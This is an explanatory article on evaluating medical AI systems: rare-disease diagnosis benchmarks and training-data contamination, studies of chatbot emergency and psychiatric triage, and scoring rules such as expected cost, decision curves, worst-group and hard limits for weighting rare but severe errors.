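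All four graders were small or old, and judging a long explanation is harder than finding a disease name in a list of five. So the 47.9% shouldn't be applied to DeepRare's scores or to a current model. But it is a good reason to have experts check a sample of the grades in any new study, especially the passes.

The DeepRare paper's abstract reports 95.4% agreement with experts on the system's "reasoning chains". For this figure, ten physicians judged whether each cited source was reliable and relevant to the system's conclusion. Good citations make an answer easier to verify, but the figure doesn't mean that 95.4% of the diagnoses were right.

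### Cases the model may have seen before

Published cases may also be in a language model's training data. Nguyen and colleagues judged this a serious risk for 18 of the 19 results they pooled. A model trained on a patient's case report may reproduce the diagnosis from that report, which it couldn't do for a new patient.

It is hard to tell how much having test cases in the training data raises scores. The low scores on the 5,213 published cases suggest that having a case in the training data is far from enough for a model to diagnose it, though a list of HPO terms may be too different from the original article for a model to recognise the case. Models did much worse on MAC Medline than on RareBench, which suggests that memorisation does help, because MAC Medline's cases appeared after 2022 and were less likely to be in the training data. But MAC Medline also has only one case per disease,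 which could explain the drop without any memorisation.

The clearest evidence comes from tests on diseases missing from a model's training data. MINT, a small language model fine-tuned to diagnose genetic diseases, ranked the correct diagnosis first (Recall@1) in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training data and 7.0% when it was not. A model that looked up information instead of relying on this training scored 13.8% on the unfamiliar diseases. A clinic using a model trained like MINT on a newly described disease should expect accuracy closer to 7.0% than to 47.6%.

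A model that searches the web may find the article a test case came from, which it couldn't do for a patient whose case hasn't been published. DeepRare's developers removed exact copies of test cases from its case bank, but that doesn't stop a web search from finding the original articles. The Boston study avoids most of this problem because the team had no diagnosis for its 376 patients when the model analysed them.

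### Patients without a rare disease

A more basic limitation of nearly all these tests is that every patient has a rare disease, or specialists already suspect one. Systems are therefore not penalized for naming a rare disease for everyone. Recall@1 does not measure false alarms, and neither it nor recall over a longer list of diagnoses can be used to calculate positive predictive value. Recall@1 also counts every disease equally, whether or not a late diagnosis would make the patient miss an effective treatment.

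RareLens, the model for first visits, was tested on distinguishing patients who have a rare disease from those who don't. At the sensitivity and specificity it showed in testing, only about 39% of its alarms would be correct in a clinic where 5% of patients have a rare disease. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepRare is mainly for patients who already know they have a rare disease, and that first suspecting one is a separate task. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) calls the work a conceptual advance but adds that its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

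Some hospitals are working on ways to identify patients who may have a rare disease. Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026) describe *RESCUE*, a system of language models designed to search all of a hospital's electronic records for patients who may need genetic testing. ThinkRare, a program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, already scans the records of several hundred thousand children using criteria that experts chose. It flags a few children for a specialist but doesn't predict which disease they have.

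According to Spichak, ThinkRare has led to 21 new diagnoses and has a success rate of 70% so far. If 70% is the share of tested children who turned out to have a rare disease, about 30 children were tested. One boy's diagnosis at age 10 also explained symptoms in his brothers and mother and gave the family access to help at school.

A success rate that high suggests the program flags only the clearest cases, and one of its developers says it finds the "low-hanging fruit". The project's manager expects the records to be worse for children who are not White or who live in rural areas, which could make the program more likely to miss these children. The 70% doesn't show how many children with a rare disease ThinkRare has missed. To estimate that, the hospital would have to test a sample of the children the program didn't flag.

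## What emergency triage tests show about severe cases

Asthma and diabetes are common, and language models have plenty of text about both to learn from. A patient with either can still die after being told to wait two days for an appointment. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage is recommending more urgent care than it requires.

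Many people now use chatbots to help them decide whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for triage advice to patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures in DHInsights.

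### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from January 9 to 11 and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine* in February. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. Each of these 60 vignettes (short written patient cases) had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender and in some cases added an obstacle to getting care or a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses.

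The chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). For half the vignettes, the physicians who set the correct answers accepted either of two adjacent levels. The main results come from the other half, where only one level was correct.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
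| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Accuracy was highest for cases of moderate severity and lowest for the least and most severe cases, where choosing a middle answer out of caution most easily leads to a mistake. Overall accuracy was 66.2%, and getting every emergency right would have raised it only to 73.1%, because emergencies made up 64 of the 480 responses.

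### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The headline finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses were about two patients.

The first is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient has low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide and can't blow out nearly as hard as usual, which together indicate approaching respiratory failure. The chatbot often described the attack as unstable or persistent, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 responses.

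The second is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis, who is thirsty and slightly nauseous but alert. The chatbot under-triaged this patient in 5 of 32 responses, all when it was given lab results, which confirm the diagnosis, rather than symptoms alone. In one, it correctly identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but didn't recommend emergency care. In others, it cited normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

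A peer reviewer objected that four emergency vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. The researchers then tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend mostly on which scenarios the researchers chose, and the original 64 responses carry about as much information as three or four independent cases, so neither rate shows how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

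The study does support a narrower claim, that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health repeatedly failed on an emergency that was still developing but had no trouble with classic ones, whose signs were unmistakable. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran the study, think the chatbot recognizes an emergency only once it is undeniable, instead of predicting how the illness will progress. The chatbot's explanations are consistent with this. But most of the evidence comes from one asthma case, and the researchers distinguished developing emergencies from classic ones after seeing the first results. They also ran the classic cases on January 27, possibly on a different version of the model. A new set of developing emergencies, written in advance, would be a much better test.

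### Family remarks and suicide warnings

Of the factors varied, the remark from family or friends had the clearest effect. Where two levels were acceptable, it raised the share of answers that differed from the chatbot's baseline answer from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 answers that changed, with or without the remark, 21 shifted toward less urgent care. Because the split was nearly even, the remark seems to make the advice less stable more than it makes it less cautious. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect on under-triage, but the test was too small to rule out a serious disparity, since the estimate for race was compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to 7.5 times the odds of under-triage.

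The researchers also found that a banner with a suicide helpline appeared in 41 of 224 responses to patients who described suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients who had active thoughts but no method. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni calls these alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts are weak evidence for that, and within each group, every appearance came from the same one of three scenarios.

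The evidence that the banner is unreliable is much stronger. For one patient who had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with them.

### OpenAI's objection and the effect of answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company says it built the tool for conversations with follow-up questions. The test prompt instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter even if it would normally ask for more details.

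A reviewer had raised the same problem before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring a letter answer makes scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They also argued that performance is probably no better with real patients, because they give less complete information than the vignettes do. Their results don't support this argument. Under-triage of emergencies was 56.2% with test results and 46.9% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Real patients can also fill in missing information by answering questions.

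Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in two studies with partly opposite results, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

The first tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages freely. The largest effect came from an asthma case in which only the answer format changed. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were correct in all 25 runs with both formats.

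An early version of the paper reported only this study and suggested that natural conversation restores performance. The researchers withdrew that as a general claim because of their second study, in which they gave six models one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes in four formats. The last column covers the four vignettes behind the 52% figure.

| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergency under-triage |
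|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Letting the models answer the original wording freely lowered overall accuracy by only about one point but doubled the measured rate of missed emergencies. Someone who compared the formats only by average accuracy would have concluded that the change hardly mattered.

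Whether these were real misses depends on the scoring. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage was rated C, "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without lab results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today". Two language models scored the answers and were told to rate the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. They disagreed on 11.5% of answers to the patient-style messages. In a small sample weighted toward difficult answers, a physician rated 20 of 23 as safe. That is reassuring about most of the advice, but "be seen today" is harder to follow late at night, when the emergency room may be the only place open.

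The replication has other limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. For comparison, they note that it missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in the variant they used. This overstates its performance, because it under-triaged the symptom-only asthma patient in all 15 of the other variants. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the study can't distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how the advice was scored.

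Their results also show that one case reveals little about a model, since the models ranked in opposite order on two descriptions of the same disease. When the models had to answer the new asthma case with a letter, Claude Opus 4.6 was always right and GPT-5.2 was usually wrong. On the original symptom-only asthma prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants, while Claude Opus did so in only 7.

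The 52% therefore isn't a good estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The asthma failure is harder to dismiss, because in every format most answers to the symptom-only version recommended less than emergency care. Either many models share a weakness or the physicians' label was too strict. The physician who audited the replication did not think emergency care was the only defensible answer for that patient.

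### Other systems and real emergency records

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. All those misses came from prompts without test results, the reverse of ChatGPT Health's pattern on ketoacidosis. OpenEvidence also over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, and declined to give a triage level in 65 responses.

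Newer general models caught even more of the emergencies. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) ran the vignettes on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. These models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, compared with 48% for ChatGPT Health, but they also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency room, compared with about 10%. Both detection rates come from the same asthma and ketoacidosis patients, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general. The newer models may also have seen the vignettes in training, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had arranged to publish them.

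Yamin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also asked each model how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which is reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked emergencies well above other cases. The researchers therefore suspect that ChatGPT Health mostly recognised the danger but set too high a threshold for acting on it. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same false-alarm rate. The January version of ChatGPT Health is no longer accessible, so nobody can retest it to settle the question.

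In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, in which two AI triage tools assigned urgency levels to 10,030 emergency department cases from hospital records. The levels run from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5. The better tool under-triaged 13.1% of all cases but 67.1% of those at level 1. Nearly all of these level 1 errors put patients at level 2, which is still a high priority. The other tool, which added explicit rules to the language model, under-triaged 85.1% of level 1 cases and put 45.1% of them at level 3 or lower. This error is far more dangerous because it places critically ill patients in the middle of the queue.

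The better tool also under-triaged 26.3% of acute neurological complaints, twice its overall rate, whereas ChatGPT Health had recognised the textbook stroke every time. The contrast is only suggestive because the systems and scales differ, but it would fit with real emergencies often lacking textbook signs.

A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study argued that people in true emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. That is probably right for most level 1 patients, but it is less convincing for someone whose asthma has been getting worse all day and who may not know it is an emergency.

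### Psychiatric emergencies across 15 chatbots

Psychiatrists often have no lab result or vital sign to settle how urgent a case is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 cases, 28 at each of four urgency levels. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to specifications from two psychiatrists, one of whom checked every case. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the cases into messages from patients or relatives.

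The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with a published 95% interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. The interval would be roughly 4% to 8% if the trials were independent, but they reuse the same 28 cases and 15 chatbots. Twelve of the 23 misses came from two cases: a patient with panic disorder who could no longer eat, sleep or stay safe alone, and a person with dementia and severe delirium. Two chatbots, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of the misses. Seven chatbots made none, but 28 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of up to 12%.

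The explanations resemble those in the asthma case. The chatbots usually described the patient's collapse accurately but chose care within 24–48 hours, often because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. In one exception, Llama 4 Maverick recognised an immediate risk from a man who had tried to break into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife, but still chose 24–48 hours. In two other responses, chatbots recommended immediate hospital admission but gave the letter for a less urgent option, so at least some errors were in the letter chosen, not the advice.

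Free-text answers did not raise the miss rate in the psychiatric study, where the chatbots missed 3.8% of emergencies when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation. The scoring rule may explain the difference from the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. The language model that scored the psychiatric answers was told to go by the most urgent action mentioned. Advice such as "see a doctor today, and go to the emergency room if it gets worse" could therefore count as emergency advice, although it would count as a miss under the replication's rule.

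In 763 of the 786 errors across all levels (97.1%), the chatbot chose a level that was too urgent. The chatbots chose the right level for only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Higher accuracy again did not reliably mean fewer missed emergencies. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the 15 chatbots, at 42.0%, and missed no emergencies. Grok-4 had the highest, at 71.8%, and missed one of the 26 emergencies. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

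The chatbots also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They chose "high" in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a clinic that asked a human to review only the less confident answers would have caught none of those emergencies. ChatGPT Health gave percentages, which were hardly more useful. Its confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and this gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between vignettes.

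The miss rate in real use may be higher than 5.5%. The study's messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact, which is a lot to expect from someone in crisis. The correct answers are also uncertain, because pairs of clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time. The miss rate was 8.1% among cases that at least three quarters of clinicians called emergencies. Two authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant that the study did not test.

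### What over-triage costs

Over-triage is usually the safe error for a single patient, but it does harm when it happens to many people at once. Heerschap and colleagues cite evidence linking crowded emergency departments to higher mortality and worse care, so an unnecessary visit can delay treatment for someone else's emergency.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, the lowest among the newer models in the test by Yamin and colleagues, the chatbot would send 1,188 people to the emergency room unnecessarily. At 28%, the highest rate, it would send 2,772. Even if it caught all 100 emergencies, more than nine in ten of its emergency referrals would be false alarms at either rate. It is a value judgement how many false alarms to accept for each emergency caught. The number of extra visits also depends on how many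 of these people would have gone anyway.

Much over-triage is milder than this. When ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home, it typically told them to make a doctor's appointment. It did so in 95.3% of responses without test results and 34.4% with them, and most people asking from home have no test results. Some of these errors are debatable. In 31 of 32 responses, the chatbot over-triaged a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, a symptom many people would want a doctor to look at.

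Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that over-triage may also erode trust in a chatbot's advice. A user who has twice gone to hospital unnecessarily on its advice might ignore a third warning that is correct.

None of these tests measured what people do with the advice. Healthcare Brew reports that an earlier British study found that general-purpose chatbots triaged users incorrectly most of the time. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that real-world triage is the "litmus test" for such tools and that human clinicians still have the advantage there.

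## How much a rare, severe error should count

Chatbots that miss fewer emergencies tend to send more people to hospital unnecessarily, so choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms one missed emergency is worth. The same choice arises between systems A and B in the opening example, where 100 of 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition. A misses 60 of those 100 and raises 99 false alarms, while B misses 5 and raises 396.

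Every scoring rule implies an exchange rate between the two errors, even if nobody chose it. As before, let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the cases and $a_g$ the system's accuracy on that group. Let $e_g = 1 - a_g$ be its error rate and $c_g$ the cost of one error. The main candidates are:

- The plain average, $\sum_g p_g a_g$, counts every case equally.
- The macro-average, $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g$, counts each of the $G$ groups equally, however few cases it has. With two groups it is the same as balanced accuracy.
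- Worst-group performance, $\min_g a_g$, looks only at the group the system handles worst.
- Expected cost, $\sum_g p_g e_g c_g$, multiplies how common a group is by how often the system errs on it and how much each error costs.
- A hard limit rejects any system with $e_g > \tau$ on a severe group, where $\tau$ is the highest tolerable error rate, and leaves the choice among the rest to another rule.

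The table applies them to A, B and two policies that don't depend on the patient. Totals are for all 10,000 patients, in units of one false alarm, so lower is better.

| Rule | A | B | Clear everyone | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.4% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Macro-average | 69.5% | 95.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst group | 40% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | 399 | 421 | 500 | 9,900 |
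| Cost if a miss equals 50 false alarms | 3,099 | 646 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Misses at most 10% of dangerous cases | no | yes | no | yes |

### The break-even between A and B

If a missed dangerous case counts as much as $c$ false alarms, A's errors add up to $99 + 60c$ and B's to $396 + 5c$. The totals are equal when $55c = 297$, so B is better than A when $c$ is above 5.4. Clearing everyone beats both when $c$ is below about 2.5, and flagging everyone beats both when $c$ is above about 1,900.

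The break-even depends on how common the condition is. For prevalence $\pi$ it is

$$c^* = \frac{\text{specificity}_A - \text{specificity}_B}{\text{sensitivity}_B - \text{sensitivity}_A} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{0.03}{0.55} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If 10% of patients had the condition, B would be better even if a miss were only half as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 2,000 had it, a miss would have to be 109 times as bad as a false alarm for B to be better. The systems are the same in both cases, but when the condition is rarer, far fewer of B's extra alarms are for people who have it.

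The plain average sets $c$ to 1, which is why clearing everyone scores best. The macro-average sets it to 99, because there are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one and each group carries half the score. For a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000, it would set $c$ to 1,999, even if the condition were a mild rash. Macro-averaging therefore weights errors by how rare a condition is, regardless of its severity. In a macro-average over diseases, the 3,135 rarest diseases in the South African estimate would make up 84% of the score, although they account for less than 1% of rare-disease patients. Such an average is a poor estimate of harm, though it is a reasonable way to check how much of a catalogue a system covers.

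### Net benefit and decision curves

Few doctors could say offhand how many false alarms a miss is worth, but many could say how likely a disease would have to be before they ordered a test. The two questions are equivalent. At a probability $p$ of disease, acting avoids an expected loss of $p \times c$ and risks an expected loss of $(1-p) \times 1$. A doctor who is indifferent at the threshold probability $p_t$ must therefore believe that

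$$c = \frac{1-p_t}{p_t}.$$

Acting at a 10% risk means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and Elkin, who introduced decision curves in 2006, used this to score a model by its net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

At a threshold of 10%, A's net benefit per 10,000 patients is $40 - 99/9 = 29$ and B's is $95 - 396/9 = 51$. Using B instead of A is worth as much as catching 22 more dangerous cases with no extra false alarms. A decision curve repeats the calculation across the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors might choose.

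| Threshold | A miss equals | A | B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 false alarms | 39 | 91 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 51 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 15 | −4 | −2,375 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −2 | −75 | −4,143 |

Clearing everyone scores zero, so a negative score means that the system is worse than having no system. The curves for A and B cross at a threshold of 15.6%, which is equivalent to the 5.4 break-even. The counts of true and false positives stay fixed along each curve because A and B only answer yes or no. A model that gives probabilities would use each $p_t$ as its cut-off for raising an alarm, so its counts would change along the curve.

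Net benefit is expected loss on a different scale, so it is still an average. It cannot exceed the prevalence of the condition, which is 100 per 10,000 patients here and would be 5 per 10,000 for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000. A single net benefit for "any serious disease" would also apply the same threshold to a slow-growing cancer and to meningitis. A hospital that wants to protect patients with a particular rare condition needs a separate decision curve for that condition.

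### When people dispute the costs

Weighting errors by expected harm, which is an error's probability multiplied by the harm it does, treats rarity and severity consistently. A disease a thousand times rarer than another counts the same if missing it does a thousand times more harm. Only harm that a correct answer would have prevented counts, so missing an untreatable disease may count less than missing a milder one that can be cured.

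People can often agree on a decision even when they disagree about the numbers behind it. Suppose an unnecessary emergency visit costs $1,000, including the delay it causes other patients, and one in 50 missed patients dies who would otherwise have lived. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, a miss costs at least $100,000, or as much as 100 false alarms. That figure would fall below 5.4 false alarms only if someone valued a life at less than $270,000 or thought that fewer than about 1 in 900 missed patients die because of the miss. People could therefore disagree tenfold about any one of these inputs and still all choose B. Sensitivity analysis tests for this by varying the disputed costs over the range people defend and checking whether the decision changes.

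The newer chatbots that Yamin and colleagues tested caught about twice as many emergencies as ChatGPT Health but also raised more false alarms. If 1% of users have an emergency, switching to one of these models is better once a miss is considered worse than a certain number of false alarms, between 4 and 39 depending on the model. If 10% do, that number is below 4 for all of them. The detection rates come from only two patients, so the range is very rough, but it shows that the share of users with real emergencies matters as much as the ethical judgment of how bad a miss is.

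Published severity weights are of limited use. For *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had an expert committee weight 30 clinical criteria from 1 to 5 by risk. Six models from 2025 scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. But a top weight of 5 is small. If dangerous cases had a weight of 5 and harmless ones a weight of 1, system A would still beat B, because 5 is below the break-even weight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes its own hand-set weights as encoding "relative severity rather than calibrated estimates of harm". Such weights can rank errors, but they don't justify treating five small errors as equal to one large one.

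The choice of weights matters most when severe errors are not much rarer than mild ones. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes, in which the number of errors of at least severity $m$ follows

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm.$$

If $b$ is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each step up the severity scale. If each step is also three times worse, minor errors cause most of the total harm. If $b$ is 0.5, errors become only about three times rarer with each step, and if each step is ten times worse, the rarest errors cause most of the harm. Two open models in the paper both had error rates of about 58.6%, but their values of $b$ differed by 0.47. If they made equally many errors at the bottom of the scale, one would make almost nine times as many as the other two steps up. Language models scored the severity, after calibration against human ratings, and the scale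 doesn't measure how much worse each step is. Still, the comparison is good evidence that an error rate alone isn't enough to rank models by harm.

### What people with rare diseases are owed

A person with a rare disease could object to judging a system by expected cost even if everyone agreed on the costs. The rule counts that person's death as much as anyone else's. But checking for a disease that affects 1 person in 2,000 produces so many false alarms per case found that a system tuned to minimise expected cost will often not check for it. The patient then has a worse chance of a correct diagnosis only because few other people have the disease.

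False alarms can also harm patients. For each extra case it found, B would unnecessarily alarm 109 patients. They may face needles, scans and days of fear, and some will suffer complications. A rule that ignored these patients would also be unfair.

This reply works less well when the harms are very unequal. Under expected cost, enough small harms can outweigh a death. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, then 1,001 unnecessary blood tests are worse than one fatal miss. Some moral philosophers reject adding up harms in this way and instead compare the strongest complaint any one person could make. On that view, the patient who dies has a much stronger complaint than anyone who had a blood test. Defenders of adding up harms reply that every screening programme already makes such trades when it decides where to stop looking. Both sides have a point, but a hospital has to set an alarm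 threshold, and any threshold short of flagging everyone allows some misses.

A hospital that wants to favour rare diseases can do it openly, by multiplying each group's cost by an equity weight $w_g$:

$$\sum_g p_g\, e_g\, c_g\, w_g.$$

Health systems already give rare cases extra weight. In 2017 NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, set a limit of £100,000 per year of healthy life gained for treatments of very rare diseases, compared with its usual £20,000 to £30,000. An explicit weight of three or four is easier to defend than the weight of 1,999 implicit in a macro-average, because people can see and debate it.

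### Protecting the worst-off group

Worst-group performance goes further and counts only the score of the lowest-scoring group. It resembles Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off, though Rawls meant that principle for the basic institutions of a society. The measure is attractive in practice because a developer can't make up for failing a small group by doing slightly better on a large one.

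Judging a system by its worst group is unreliable when the groups are small. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on each of 20 diseases, and the test has five cases of each. The chance that at least one disease scores 60% or lower is about 82%, so the lowest score usually reflects chance. A tester can require a minimum number of cases per group, but that excludes the rarest diseases, where the safeguard is most needed. Pooling related diseases is a better compromise.

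The rule can also make nearly everyone worse off. Suppose system X is right on 98% of common cases and 80% of rare ones, while system Y is right on 82% of both. Y ranks higher under the worst-group rule. If 100 of 10,000 patients are rare cases, Y makes two fewer errors among them and 1,584 more among everyone else. Few people with a rare disease would choose Y, especially as they get common illnesses too. A developer can avoid this outcome by accepting a gain for the worst group only if no other group loses more than a set amount. It also helps to compare a system's accuracy on each group with that of the best available system or doctor, because a group may score lowest when its cases are hard for everyone, as may be true of the skin lesions that needed a biopsy.

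### Hard limits and their price

A hospital could reject any system that misses more than 10% of dangerous cases. Better results on sore throats could then not make up for too many missed heart attacks. A limit matters most when the system's developer also chooses how much weight each error gets, because a firm limit is harder to adjust after the results come in. It also avoids the need to put a number on the harm of the worst outcomes, where such estimates are least reliable.

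However, every limit on misses adds false alarms. Suppose the hospital tightened the limit to 2%, and B could meet it only by wrongly flagging another 2,000 patients to catch 3 of the 5 cases it still misses. That is about 667 false alarms for each extra case caught. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, enforcing the limit would make patients worse off. A limit also needs to be paired with another rule, because a system that flags everyone passes any limit on misses. A sensible combination is to set the limit after checking how many false alarms it adds per extra case caught, publish that figure, and choose the system with the lowest expected harm among those that pass.

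A low observed miss rate may also not be enough evidence to pass. B missed 5 of 100 dangerous cases, but the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is slightly over 10%, so B would narrowly fail if the hospital required statistical proof that the rate was below 10%.

Thresholds on the quality of an answer raise similar problems. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes/no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Eleven leading models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average. When answers that met fewer than 10 criteria earned nothing, and credit counted up from there, scores fell to between 17.8% and 32.9%. The researchers based this minimum on the average for 285 answers written by physicians. The median physician answer met 9 criteria, so at least half of these answers would have earned nothing. The criteria also have equal weight, so, as the researchers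 acknowledge, an answer can reach the minimum while omitting the one instruction that would have saved the patient.

### RadSaFE-200: labelling each wrong answer by harm

All of these rules except the plain average require someone to decide which errors are severe or which cases belong together. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) labelled the errors before running any model. Their test, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form, with 865 possible answers in total. A radiologist marked about a third of the answers as high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

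The researchers tested 34 open models, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, in six conditions. The table shows averages across the models. The last column, the share of all errors that were high-risk, can be calculated from the other two.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Share of errors that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
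| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |
| Standard retrieval from Radiopaedia, a reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Agentic retrieval (several rounds of search and synthesis) | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| A radiologist's explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| A radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

Agentic retrieval was more accurate overall than standard retrieval, making 2.8 fewer ordinary errors per 100 questions but 0.7 more high-risk ones. Standard retrieval is therefore better if a high-risk error is more than about four times as bad as an ordinary one, and many doctors would say it is. But the evidence for the increase in high-risk errors is weak. The researchers ran no significance test on it, and 0.7 points is between one and two questions out of 200. A second radiologist, who labelled all the answers independently, agreed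 with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The result shows that severe errors can increase even when accuracy improves, but it is not a good reason to avoid agentic retrieval.

The radiologist's explanations improved the models' results by far more than any disagreement about labels could account for. But the radiologist wrote them knowing the correct answers, so the improved results show how well models do with ideal evidence, which no hospital can supply for a new patient.

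High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. When models saw only the question, more than half of them gave a high-risk answer on each of 15 questions. Those questions made up 7.5% of the test but accounted for about 46% of its high-risk errors. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk answer. The researchers also had four teams of three models vote on each answer, but on average the teams did slightly worse than their best member, partly because all three members often chose the same wrong answer.

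Because of this clustering, a high-risk rate depends heavily on a few of the test's questions, just as the triage results depended on one patient with asthma. Replacing the 15 questions with average ones would roughly halve the rate. The clustering also gives reviewers a short list of questions to check first. A question that every model gets wrong may expose a shared weakness or have a doubtful answer key.

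### NOHARM: severe errors of omission

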